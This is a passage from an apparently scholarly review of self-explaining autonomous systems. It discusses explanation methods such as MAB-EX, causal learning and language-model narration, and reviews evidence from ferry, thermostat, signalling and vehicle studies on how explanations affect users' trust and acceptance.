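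In the monitor phase, the software records which lane her car is in and how the controller responds. It would also record any question she asked. In the analyse phase, it looks for a situation that needs explaining. Here the designers have specified only one, in which the controller has refused a car in her lane. A more general system would have to detect unusual behaviour itself, which is a separate problem.

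The build phase finds the reasons, and Blumreiter and colleagues consider it the hardest phase. They describe two ways to do it. One is a tree of causes that an expert draws by hand. The event "vehicle stops" is at the top, and the possible reasons are below it. Each reason has a condition the software can check and a sentence it can output. The software follows the branches whose conditions are true and gives a more detailed explanation the further down it goes.

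The other way uses a model that the software can run. For the roadworks, the model consists of a few rules:

- An approaching car must register with the controller.
- The controller lets the car in unless another rule forbids it.
- The controller must refuse the car while others are coming through from the opposite side.
- The controller must refuse an ordinary car while a priority vehicle is registered.
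- An emergency vehicle becomes a priority vehicle when it registers.

The designers attach a short rationale to the actions in these rules. When the driver's car registers, both rules that require a refusal apply, so the software collects the rationale from each.

In the explain phase, the software turns these fragments into an explanation suited to the recipient. The driver learns that she is not allowed to enter because other cars are passing in the opposite direction and a priority vehicle has registered. Either reason would have been enough to stop her, but knowing both helps. If she knew only about the oncoming cars, she would expect to move off once they had passed, and would be puzzled again when the display still showed that she had to stop.

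She can then ask why a priority vehicle has registered. The software searches back through the model's earlier states until it finds the event that made this true, the registration of an emergency vehicle. The same model could run forwards to estimate when she can go.

In theory, this last phase uses a model of the recipient, so that an engineer gets technical detail and a driver does not. In the example, it does little more than join two sentences, and the explanation still begins "Entering is disallowed", which sounds more like a developer's wording than a driver's.

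Trees and executable models have different strengths. An expert can draw a tree for a system that is already in use, with little or no change to its software, and can control exactly how much the tree discloses. But the tree covers only the events the expert thought of, and it describes conditions at one moment, so it cannot predict anything or explain a sequence of events. It may also give a reason that is true but did not cause the behaviour. Blumreiter and colleagues mention that the controller might hold a car back to be fair to others that have waited longer. If the tree lacked that branch and a car was coming the other way, the software would give the oncoming car as the reason.

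An executable model can avoid this error if the controller runs on it. The explanation then comes from the same rules that produced the refusal, much as it does in GridStix, but engineers must write that part of the system in a special language from the start. Blumreiter and colleagues also allow engineers to keep the model in a separate layer used only for explaining. That would be easier to add to an existing product, but whenever the controller changed, the explanations could be wrong until someone updated the model.

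Neither approach can immediately explain behaviour that its model doesn't contain. This is awkward because people most want explanations of the most surprising events, which the model is also least likely to cover. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of an automated car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. They propose that the system should then learn the missing connection from data, or ask experts or other systems for it, so that it can explain the event later.

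Blumreiter and colleagues present the roadworks example as a sketch and did not test it on drivers. They cite earlier work in which operators of autonomous underwater vehicles understood the vehicles better after using an explanation system based on trees of this kind.

### Learning the causes

Drawing a tree or writing rules by hand takes expert time, so it would be useful if a system could learn its explanation model from data. But most learning methods find correlations, which may not be causal. A driverless ferry's log might show that it stops more often on sunny days, because sunshine brings out kayaks and the ferry stops for them. Software that relied on the correlation could wrongly tell a passenger that the ferry had stopped because of the sun.

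Causal learning tries to separate the two. The basic test is to change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. The ferry keeps going if the kayak disappears and the sun stays out, but stops if the sun disappears and the kayak stays. Engineers can make such changes directly in a simulator. When they have only a log of past crossings, they must assume which factors could have influenced which, and a wrong assumption can lead them to identify the wrong cause.

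Beyer and colleagues describe a 2023 plan by Al-Falouji and others, including Tomforde, for a ferry of this kind. The system would detect unusual behaviour, use causal learning to find its cause, and add context such as the time. A group led by Kridalukmana went further and tested explanations in a driving simulator. Their software used a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It displayed an explanation in the simulation video whenever an event required one. Because the group based the network on an existing theory of situational awareness, their work does not show that a system can discover causes for itself.

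Explaining why Bluetooth did not break up the GridStix network takes data from the river, because the answer depends on radio waves, trees and river banks. Why the software switched to Bluetooth is a separate question, which engineers can often answer by running the decision again with one input changed. Gajcin and colleagues (2026) use this second kind of explanation for bike-sharing, showing a similar situation in which the learned controller would have chosen another transfer. This works even if nobody can interpret the controller's neural network. The recipient learns of a change that would have altered the decision, but there may be many such changes, and the software has to pick one that she will find informative.

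### Language models as narrators

Most of the systems described so far produce text by joining or filling in prewritten sentences. A large language model could take the same facts and phrase them for the person asking. In the GridStix case, the software would supply the failed claim, the measurements, the old and new radio, and a note that the reader is a local flood warden. The language model would write the message and answer her questions in ordinary language. It could also turn her questions into searches of the system's history, so she would not have to use the query language. In terms of MAB-EX, the language model would carry out the explain phase, and the earlier phases would still have to find the reason.

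Beyer and colleagues consider language models particularly promising because they combine fluent text with general knowledge of the world, but only one of the 24 studies that meet their definition uses one. In that study, Rashid and colleagues gave a language model a web address and asked it to decide whether the address belonged to a phishing scam and to justify the decision in no more than 40 words. Because the model both decides and explains, there is no separate record of the decision to compare with the text. When a language model only narrates decisions made elsewhere in the system, an engineer can check each statement against the trace.

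That check is necessary because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the system made its decision. Some earlier work deliberately did not aim for this accuracy. Blumreiter and colleagues cite a 2017 system by Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl that used a neural network to translate a software agent's actions into the reasons a person might give in the same situation. These "rationalisations" need not match how the agent made its choice.

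The review probably understates how much researchers now use language models, since its literature search ended in April 2025. Only five of the 105 papers named language models as a topic for future work, including the one by Rashid and colleagues. Causal learning received about as little attention, with four papers, including one of the 24.

### How far have built systems come?

Beyer and colleagues propose six levels of self-explainability, modelled on the levels of automation for cars. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the heating controller.

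| Level | What the system can do | The boiler starts at 4.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It offers no explanation. | The owner hears the boiler and has to guess. |
| 1 | It has an explanation that someone can call up while it runs. | The owner can press a button to find out why. |
| 2 | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. | A message about the cold night appears on her phone. |
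| 3 | It can tailor explanations to different groups. | A heating engineer gets the estimated rate of cooling instead. |
| 4 | It adapts explanations to particular needs or expands on them when asked. | The owner can ask why hotter water at six would not have done. |
| 5 | It can explain all its behaviour, including future and hypothetical behaviour, to every relevant group. | She can ask what the controller would do if she left a window open all night. |

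Nothing that anyone has built goes beyond Level 2. Of the 24 studies, 11 describe concepts or theories, and the level that the reviewers give them is the one they aim for. Another eight have something working but reach only Level 1. That leaves five systems at Level 2:

- a smart home in which separate components report to a central explainer
- a model car that detects unusual behaviour and matches it to a list of known causes
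- the driving simulator by Kridalukmana's group
- software for an aircraft assembly line that reports bottlenecks and recommends improvements
- a program that finds camouflaged objects in images and shows what gives them away

The smart home and the model car are proofs of concept. The program for camouflaged objects doesn't quite fit the list, because it explains how it classified an image but does not adapt anything.

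The review classes the GridStix method as a concept intended to reach Level 2. It rates MAB-EX higher but is inconsistent about the level. The text describes MAB-EX as the only approach to reach Level 4 in concept, but the results table puts it at Level 3 and a proposal by Drechsler and colleagues at Level 4. The difference matters little in practice, since neither group has built more than a small part of its proposal.

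On this scale, a system that explains itself only on request cannot rise above Level 1, however well it answers, while one that volunteers a single stock sentence at the right moment can reach Level 2. Many owners would probably prefer the first system, but the ranking makes sense as a measure of how much the system does without human help, which is what the "self" in self-explanation refers to. The scale does not measure whether the explanations are correct or whether anyone understands them.

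Researchers have no agreed way to measure that either, so results from different systems are hard to compare. Beyer and colleagues found that each team picked measures that suited its own system, such as accuracy, completeness, or fidelity to the underlying model. Many preferred scores that can be computed automatically, because studies with users take time and money. When researchers do test explanations on people, they typically have them perform a task with and without the explanations, and compare the results or ask whether the explanations helped.

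None of the 24 studies tested robustness, which is whether an explanation stays much the same when the situation changes only slightly. One project that used a language model measured how readable and coherent its explanations were, but a well-written explanation that gave the wrong reason could score highly on both.

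## Do users reject autonomous systems that do not explain themselves?

People often keep using autonomous systems that do not explain themselves. They may override, work around or complain about these systems, but researchers have little evidence that people give up a system because it offers no explanation. The claim that users will give up such systems has nevertheless appeared in the literature on self-adaptive systems since at least 2010, usually with a citation.

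### Where the claim comes from

Bencomo and three colleagues warn that users may stop using a system they cannot understand, and cite three works in support. One is a 1988 conference paper by Gillies and Hart, a human-computer interaction case study that applied ideas from knowledge-based software to image processing. Another is Muir's *Trust in automation: Part I*, from 1994. The third is a research agenda for self-adaptive systems that three of the four had helped to write.

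In their research agenda *Requirements-Aware Systems* (2010), Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues call it a well-known problem that users may not understand or trust self-adaptive systems and may therefore stop using them. Their only source for this is Muir. They describe the benefit of explanations as an "intuition" that users who can query the system's decisions are less likely to abandon it, and may even come to prefer its choices to their own. They also cite an experiment in which some kinds of explanation improved trust and understanding, but that result does not show whether users abandon systems that give no explanation.

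Parra-Ullauri and colleagues repeated the warning in 2020, citing only the 2010 agenda. But they changed the reason users leave from finding the system unintelligible to not trusting it. People can distrust a system they understand, so evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Apart from Gillies and Hart, the citations lead back to Muir, whose theoretical paper proposes a model of trust in machines that draws on theories of trust between people. The experiments that tested the model were published two years later and suggest that the machine's competence is the main influence on trust. Both older papers also predate IBM's introduction of autonomic computing in 2001, so neither is about self-adaptive systems in the present sense.

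The claim may still be true. The operator of an automatic plant in 1994 and the owner of a learning thermostat today have much the same problem when the machine does something unexpected. But the claim was a plausible hypothesis, and a reader who saw it in 2020 with a citation attached could easily have mistaken it for a finding.

The word "may" also makes the claim hard to test, because a single owner who gave up would make it true. A strong version of the claim is that people generally will not keep using an autonomous system unless it explains itself. A weaker version is that people lose some confidence in a system that surprises them without explanation. Both could matter to a manufacturer, but only the strong version makes explanation a condition of use.

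### The Trondheim ferry

The first public trial of the *milliAmpere2* ran from 21 September to 9 October 2022. The ferry carried some 1,500 people on about 500 crossings, each lasting about three minutes at roughly three knots. Researchers gave passengers questionnaires, interviewed them, and asked a few to compare two information screens.

The questionnaires produced the most data. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports that 884 passengers answered a short questionnaire before boarding and another after the crossing. The researchers defined acceptance as passengers' ratings of the ferry's safety, trustworthiness and reliability on five-point scales. This is closer to what other researchers call trust than to willingness to use the ferry. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how the ride changed passengers'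 opinions, but not how explanations affected them, because the trial did not compare passengers who received explanations with those who did not.

The sample is also poorly suited to detecting rejection, because everyone in it was about to board. After the follow-up trial in 2024, Veitch and colleagues warned that the results may be too optimistic because the people surveyed were willing to ride and had perhaps sought out the ferry.

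The 164 interviews from 2022 have the same limitation, but they show what passengers thought was missing. Petermann and colleagues drew six design guidelines from them, which include making the ferry's behaviour transparent, making its timing predictable, and finding other ways to provide the information a crew would normally give. These are good reasons to improve the ferry, but the people interviewed had just used it in its existing form.

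The study of the two screens bears most directly on explanation, although it was small. Petermann, Papachristos and Alsos (2023), in *Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, recruited 15 passengers aged 21 to 53 who had seen two designs on two ten-inch displays on the ferry's mast. The simple design had a progress bar and a picture of the ferry's current state, with a one-word label and a short description. The technical one had a map with the planned path, the speed in knots, the battery level, a compass, detected objects, and details of every thruster. Thirteen of the 15 passengers preferred the simple design.

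The passengers also sorted 15 pieces of information by importance, from 1 to 10. Some of the average ratings were:

| Information | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Current state (such as halted, docking or object detected) | 9.0 |
| Map with planned path and position | 8.8 |
| Continuous progress of the journey | 8.5 |
| System health | 7.4 |
| Explanation of the current state | 6.0 |
| Object detection | 5.2 |
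| Thruster information | 2.6 |
| View from the laser sensor | 1.9 |

These results may understate passengers' interest in explanations, which looks only moderate, because the top item already gives some reasons. If the ferry stops and the screen reads "object detected", the passenger knows why it has stopped, and a longer explanation adds little. Some passengers also wanted the map to show surrounding traffic so that they could see why the ferry had stopped or changed course. Passengers seem to have wanted short explanations rather than data they would have to interpret themselves.

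Petermann and colleagues conclude that passengers trust a system more when it gives them less information than when it gives them everything. They based this on which design people preferred and on comments such as one passenger's remark that technical details felt "rather unsafe" when they were hard to understand. They did not compare trust between a group shown the simple screen and a group shown the technical one. The effect may well be real, but a preference for a cleaner screen among 15 people cannot establish it.

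They also asked how passengers would feel about a ferry that gave no information. Eight of the 15 thought it would be less trustworthy, and five thought it would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Six said it would feel somewhat unsafe, and seven were neutral about its safety. None reported low trust or felt unsafe when they considered getting information from either a screen or the safety host.

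This supports the weak claim, though passengers had to imagine the ferry that did not explain itself. It is almost no evidence about the strong claim, because a passenger can rate a ferry a point lower on a trust scale and still board it. One of the 15 said that technical knowledge made no difference to whether they would board.

Passengers on the real ferry could also get explanations, because a safety host was aboard every crossing, as in 2024. They asked the host how the ferry worked, what it was doing and how far it had got. Many of those interviewed in the first week said they would expect more information from the ferry itself if there were no staff. The trial therefore showed that people will board an autonomous ferry when a person is there to explain it, but it did not test whether they would board without that person.

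*User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes a study of an autonomous shuttle that did include a comparison group. Its 36 passengers rode for about eight minutes on the same route in real traffic, 18 with a display of driving data and 18 without. The groups differed in their ratings of ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control, but not on any of the questionnaire's other scales. All 18 people without the display still completed the journey and the questionnaires. However, a display of driving data is not quite an explanation, and everyone had again agreed to ride.

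### Living with a learning thermostat

A three-minute ferry ride gives people little opportunity to become frustrated, whereas a thermostat acts every day and its owners can remove it if it frustrates them.

In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people living with the Nest, a thermostat that learns a heating schedule from its owners' adjustments and uses sensors to detect when they are out. Ten of the participants also kept a diary for three weeks. Owners generally liked the device, but they found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. They struggled to understand how it worked, and several developed workarounds.

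This roughly fits the weak claim. The owners were confused and got less out of the learning features, but they had not rejected the thermostat as a whole. Researchers would have missed the problem if they had asked only whether the owners still had a Nest, and might have wrongly expected the owners to get rid of it if they had asked only whether they understood it.

The study also found that the Nest could sense what people did but not why, a problem that explanation alone could not solve. Suppose an owner turns up the heating one evening because a guest is cold. The thermostat registers the warmer setting and may treat it as a habit. If it later gave the faithful explanation "I am heating the room because you turned the temperature up last Tuesday", the owner would see the mistake, but the thermostat would still have no information about the guest. Yang and Newman therefore suggested letting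 owners mark some behaviour as an exception. They also proposed that people should be able to learn how the device works by using it, without having to study it.

Similarly, the owners of the imaginary vacuum cleaner understood why it cleaned by day but still wanted it to behave differently. In both cases, the explanation is useful mainly because it shows the owner what to correct.

### Do people want explanations from everyday software?

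People seldom seem to want explanations from everyday intelligent software when its mistakes have only minor consequences, which suggests that they would not abandon it for failing to explain itself. *Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) reports two studies of such software. In the first, 21 people were interviewed, and they often felt that they understood the software well enough without explanations and expected reading one to take more effort than it was worth. In the second, 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

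This is strong evidence against the idea that people need constant explanations, but weaker evidence against explanations in general, because an average over diary entries weights every occasion equally. An owner might be indifferent to 93 ordinary actions by her heating controller, then decide whether to keep it based on the few that woke her in the night. Bunt and colleagues also chose low-stakes software. A user can ignore a poor recommendation, but a ferry passenger cannot easily ignore an unexpected turn.

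Still, the people in this study kept using software that gave few explanations, and most of the time they did not miss them. The strong claim that users reject autonomous systems that do not explain themselves is false for this kind of software.

### Robotaxis and AI assistants

Robotaxis are a harder test because passengers trust the car with their safety. People in several American and Chinese cities pay to ride in them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) draws on interviews with riders who had taken anywhere from fewer than five rides to more than 100. Repeated use is better evidence of acceptance than a first ride, which a person may take only out of curiosity.

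But robotaxis do give passengers some information. According to Petermann and colleagues, Waymo's screens in 2022 showed the car's position on the street, the pedestrians and vehicles it had detected, the destination and the remaining time, and passengers could choose what to display. When the car brakes and the screen shows a pedestrian ahead, most passengers can work out the reason.

A robotaxi's screen probably counts as explanation under Leue and colleagues' first definition, since it adds to what a typical passenger understands. Beyer and colleagues would want the system to state the cause, which the screen leaves the passenger to infer. Robotaxis are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that people will ride only in vehicles that state their reasons, but they do little to refute the claim that people want some way of telling what the vehicle is responding to.

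Repeated use does not prove that riders have accepted autonomy. A rider may choose a robotaxi only because it is cheaper or nearer than a taxi with a driver. To find out whether riders accept the car's driving, an operator would have to ask them, or see which they choose when an ordinary taxi costs the same and arrives just as quickly.

AI assistants are widely used, although nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. Their popularity shows that people do not insist on understanding how a product works, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about self-adaptive systems. First, an assistant readily gives reasons when asked, even if they do not reflect how it produced the answer, so users do not see it as refusing to explain itself. Second, users can usually read an answer and decide what to do with it, while a heating controller or an autonomous ferry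 acts without waiting for them to decide.

People sometimes rely on automation too much, without demanding reasons from it. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which is one of the few documented cases of real users doing so. They present it as a case of too little trust, not of missing explanation.

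### Do people leave because a system makes mistakes?

A rival account is that people stop using automation after they see it fail. The experiments that followed Muir's theoretical paper support this. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators supervise a simulated industrial process, which they could leave to the automation or control by hand. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they did not. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought it was.

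Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even an error that did not affect the system's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component also spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. By analogy, an owner who catches her heating controller misjudging the morning schedule might start to doubt its frost protection without trusting her burglar alarm any less.

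The citations in the most prominent source for the claim about intelligibility lead to Muir and Moray's experiments, in which people rejected automation because they thought it performed poorly. Muir and Moray did not set out to compare competence with explanation, and their results are consistent with both mattering. But the results do not show that operators stopped using the automation because its behaviour was not explained to them.

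Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar pattern with forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, participants could earn money by accurately predicting how well business-school applicants would go on to do, and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had first watched the model at work, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

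These experiments were short, and participants could easily reject the machine. They could switch to manual control in a simulator or choose a human's forecast, but a passenger on an autonomous boat in the middle of a canal cannot take over the steering. The results may therefore overstate how quickly people abandon a system that is inconvenient to replace.

For self-adaptive systems, the two accounts also overlap, because a sensible adaptation can look like a mistake. For example, the navigation system's detour around an accident looks like a mistake to a driver who doesn't know about the accident. If any sign of incompetence damages trust, an unexplained detour may damage it even though the route was right. A short explanation could prevent that. But if the map was wrong, a faithful explanation would confirm the system's error and give the driver good reason to trust it less.

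### A reliable system that says little

The accounts differ on whether people will keep using a system that works well but gives no reasons. We would expect them to abandon it if they need explanations, but to keep it if errors are what make people leave.

For decades, British railway signallers have worked with software that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show signallers which route it will set next. They can switch it off, but seldom do except during severe disruption. More often they leave it running and force or block particular decisions.

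Researchers observed 21 experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time, recording their activity every five seconds, and then asked them about the software. The signallers spent an average of 9% of the time intervening, ranging from 1% to 19%. Only one chose not to use the software at all. Overall trust was no better than neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted it.

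This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. The signallers had lukewarm opinions of software that did not show what it was going to do, but nearly all of them used it. They were free to switch it off, although employees may generally have less freedom than customers to abandon a system.

The weak claim has better support. Among signallers using the same kind of workstation, those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more. The two groups gave similar answers to all three questions about the software's competence, although laboratory studies had consistently found competence to be one of the strongest influences on trust.

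Competence may still have mattered. The signallers agreed that the software performed well in normal conditions, and most thought it performed badly in disruption. Differences in their understanding could explain why some intervened more than others, but their opinions of the software's competence varied too little to do so.

The comparison involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Seven of the 19 statements on the questionnaire showed statistically significant differences, where about one would be expected by chance. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Signallers may leave the software alone because they understand it, or they may come to understand it by leaving it alone and watching what it does. Signallers who intervene often may also be right to do so.

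These signallers had learned how the software worked through training and at least five years of use each, rather than from its explanations. The owner of a new heating controller has neither, and if it does something strange in the first week, she can find out why only from the controller, the manual or the helpline.

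## Do explanations raise trust and acceptance in experiments?

Unlike the ferry trials in Trondheim, some experiments have shown people the same system with and without explanations. They have found that explanations usually improve understanding and often raise trust a little. There is much less evidence that explanations make people more willing to use a system, partly because experimenters have measured "acceptance" in ways that have little to do with continued use.

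### "Why" and "why not"

Like Bencomo and colleagues, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) worried that people may lose trust in systems they cannot understand and stop accepting them. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, they studied software that acts on what it senses about a person's situation rather than on commands. They showed more than 200 people examples of the software's behaviour, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested how well the participants understood it.

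For the heating controller, a "why" answer might be "The boiler started at 4.30 because it was minus eight outside and the rooms were cooling quickly." A "why not" answer explains why something did not happen, such as "The boiler did not wait until six because the rooms would have reached only 17 degrees by seven." Participants who received "why" answers understood the system better and reported more trust. Those who received "why not" answers understood it less well but still performed adequately.

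This experiment is good evidence that the right explanation improves understanding, and some evidence that trust follows. It could not test the worry about acceptance, because participants only studied examples of software they would never have to use.

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) came a little closer to measuring acceptance. It showed 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, 21 different explanations for a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A bar chart of other users' ratings was the most convincing. A statement of how often the site had been right also did well, as did a mention of a favourite actress. Some explanations, such as statistical correlations between items, were hard to understand and made people less likely to accept the recommendation.

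So a bad explanation can be worse than none. The site's past record persuaded people even though it didn't explain why the site recommended a particular film. That record is evidence of competence, which Muir and Moray had found to be the main influence on operators' trust in automation.

### Accepting a recommendation without accepting the system

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, measured acceptance of the recommendations separately from acceptance of the system. Their 60 volunteers used a program that recommends works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Each person rated some pictures, the program looked for others with properties in common, such as the artist or theme, and the person then chose six works for a short presentation about their taste in art.

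Nineteen of the volunteers saw a "why" link with each recommendation, which listed the properties it shared with works they had liked. Another 19 saw a percentage showing how sure the program was, and 22 saw neither. After the task, the researchers asked all the volunteers to imagine choosing a free print from another part of the collection, either by searching a catalogue for two minutes or by letting the program offer them three works.

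| Measure | No explanation (22 people) | "Why" link (19 people) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six chosen (median) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Would let the program select the print | 11 | 10 | No |
| Intention to use the program again, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4.2 | 4.7 | No |
| Perceived competence, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 | No |

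People with the "why" link accepted more of the program's suggestions but were no more willing to leave the next choice to it. Across all 60 volunteers, the two kinds of acceptance did not correlate reliably. In the same way, an explanation might persuade the owner of a heating controller to accept one early start without persuading her to keep the controller. Cramer and colleagues found from interviews that people chose between the program and the catalogue mainly according to whether they thought they needed help.

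Explanations may still have raised trust. All three questionnaire scores were half a point higher with explanations, and an experiment with about 20 people in each group can easily miss an effect of that size. The positive result is also less certain, because the researchers left out volunteers in the "why" group who never used the link. This removed the people least interested in explanations from that group only.

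They also scored 21 participants' descriptions of how the program worked, to measure how well the volunteers understood it. Those with the "why" link understood it better. But how well people understood the program was unrelated to how well they thought they understood it (the correlation was 0.005). It was perceived understanding that correlated with trust and with the intention to use the program again. Researchers who only ask people whether they understand a system may therefore be measuring a feeling of understanding that correlates with trust, rather than actual understanding.

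The percentages had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. One volunteer liked a work that the program had given a confidence score of 8% and disliked one that had scored 27%.

Explanations may also change individual people's trust without changing the average. In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) report that people's opinions of the program's competence were related to its actual competence only when it explained its recommendations. If an explanation raises trust among people whom a program serves well and lowers it among the others, average trust may stay the same even though more people judge the program correctly.

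### A car that gives its reason

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested explanations from a machine that acts by itself, unlike the art program, which only made suggestions. Sixty-four university students drove in a simulator for about half an hour. When debris or a jaywalker appeared, the car braked automatically. One group heard a voice announce what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), one heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both, and one heard nothing.

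Afterwards the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The researchers combined these ratings into an index of "machine acceptance", which averaged 24.3 for students who had heard the reason and 21.4 for the others. The difference, about three quarters of a point per word on a ten-point scale, is statistically significant. By a standard calculation, hearing the reason accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

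The message that gave both the action and the reason had mixed effects. Drivers who heard it ran over the edge of the road least often, about once on average, compared with almost three times for those who heard only "Car is braking". But they also felt the worst, on a measure of anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Koo and colleagues suspect that the longer message was too much to take in while driving. The difference in driving may be partly due to chance, because it appeared on only one of six measures. Still, a manufacturer that tested only which message drivers liked would have chosen "Obstacle ahead" and missed that another message might be safer.

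### How strong is the link with trust?

Researchers have since run enough studies for meta-analysis. The broadest one, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), pooled 90 studies of many kinds of AI system and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22).

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation of 0.2 gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in people's trust. If the whole correlation came from experiments with two equal groups, one of which received explanations, a randomly chosen person from that group would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. If explanations made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

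Results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a similar new study would probably lie between 0 and 0.4. A designer who adds explanations to a product could therefore see almost no change in trust or a fairly large one.

The 0.2 estimate may overstate the effect of explanations, because the included studies had to report suitable statistics but did not have to compare people with and without explanations. In a survey, people who like a product may rate it as both easy to understand and trustworthy. Trust can also affect whether people use explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI system that offered a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more made more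 use of its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less use of the evidence (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

On the other hand, 0.2 could be too low an estimate for the explanations that an adaptive system should give. Thirty of the 90 studies used techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which Beyer and colleagues do not count as self-explanation. Most of the systems in the analysis also made predictions or gave advice, so the result may not apply to a system that runs a boiler or a boat.

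### Fourteen studies of automated vehicles

Autonomous vehicles are closer to the systems that concern Bencomo and colleagues. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed experiments with cars for lessons that designers of autonomous ships could use. They found 25 relevant studies published between January 2015 and January 2023, 14 of which measured trust directly. In the following table, a fall in anxiety counts as an improvement.

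| What researchers measured | Studies | Significant improvement | Improvement not shown to be significant | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Preference for automated driving | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Anxiety | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

(The counts come from the review's list of individual results. Its text reports more significant falls in anxiety than the list supports.)

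Of the seven studies that found a significant rise in trust, one found that the effect varied with how risky people thought the situation was, and another found that it varied with the timing of the explanation.

None of the 14 studies found that explanations reduced trust. If explanations had no effect, we would expect about as many small falls in trust as small rises, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. However, researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

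The six non-significant rises are weak evidence against the claim, because the experiments were small. Those that tested for significance had a median of 40 participants. If the true correlation is 0.2, an experiment that divides 40 people into two groups will detect it only about a quarter of the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 200 people. (Experiments in which everyone tries both versions can use fewer.) We should therefore expect a small effect to produce a mixture of significant and non-significant results.

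The larger experiments also suggest that the effect is small. The largest, with 340 participants, found a rise in trust that was barely statistically significant. In one with 118 participants, the result fell just short of significance, and one with 101 found no sign of an effect.

Some of the 14 studies are weak evidence either way. One had eight participants and no statistical test. Another based its conclusion about significance on Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions on a questionnaire get consistent answers and cannot show whether explanations changed those answers.

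The most informative of the small studies may be one by Körber, Prasch and Bengler from 2018, in which an automated car asked drivers to take over and later explained why. The 40 participants understood the system better with the explanations but did not trust it more. In a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence, the results for understanding were about 15 times more likely if explanations had an effect than if they had none. The results for trust were about three times more likely if explanations had no effect, which is modest support for that conclusion. Many arguments for self-explanation assume that better understanding leads to more trust, but this experiment showed no sign of that.

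### What experimenters call acceptance

In Koo and colleagues' experiment, explanations led some students to rate a simulated car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Koo and colleagues call the index of these four words "machine acceptance" in their text, but refer to trust in the caption to the graph of the same scores. Ranjan and colleagues list the same result as a change in "preference". A reader who came across the three descriptions separately could think that explanations had improved three different things.

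None of those words is about using the car. A driver might well call a car dominant because it kept overruling her, and refuse to buy one for that reason.

Other researchers measure "acceptance" differently. The Trondheim study used ratings of the ferry's safety, trustworthiness and reliability. Herlocker and colleagues asked people whether they would see a film. Cramer and colleagues counted pictures, asked about a hypothetical choice and had people rate their intentions. Explanations may raise acceptance on some of these measures and not on others, as Cramer and colleagues found with the art program. These measures can all be useful, but none shows whether people keep using a system.

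Measures of trust vary too. Ranjan and colleagues found four established questionnaires commonly used for automated vehicles. One covers qualities such as competence, predictability and faith, while another includes how risky the drive seemed and whether the driver would rather do something other than watch the road. An explanation could make a car seem more predictable without making it seem more competent, so it might raise the score on one questionnaire but not the other. Several research teams also wrote some or all of their own questions.

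Cramer and colleagues noticed that some volunteers said they trusted the art program but still preferred to choose their own pictures. They suggest that in such cases, studying whether people are willing to delegate a task may be better than asking about trust. This seems sensible for self-adaptive systems, which are meant to make decisions for people.

### What people say and what they do

Measuring behaviour often gives different results from questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that measured trust by whether people relied on an AI system. It tested counterfactual explanations, which say what change would have led to a different decision. A "point" version for the heating controller might be "The boiler would have waited until six if it had been minus two outside", while an "interval" version would give a range, such as "anywhere between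 minus three and plus ten".

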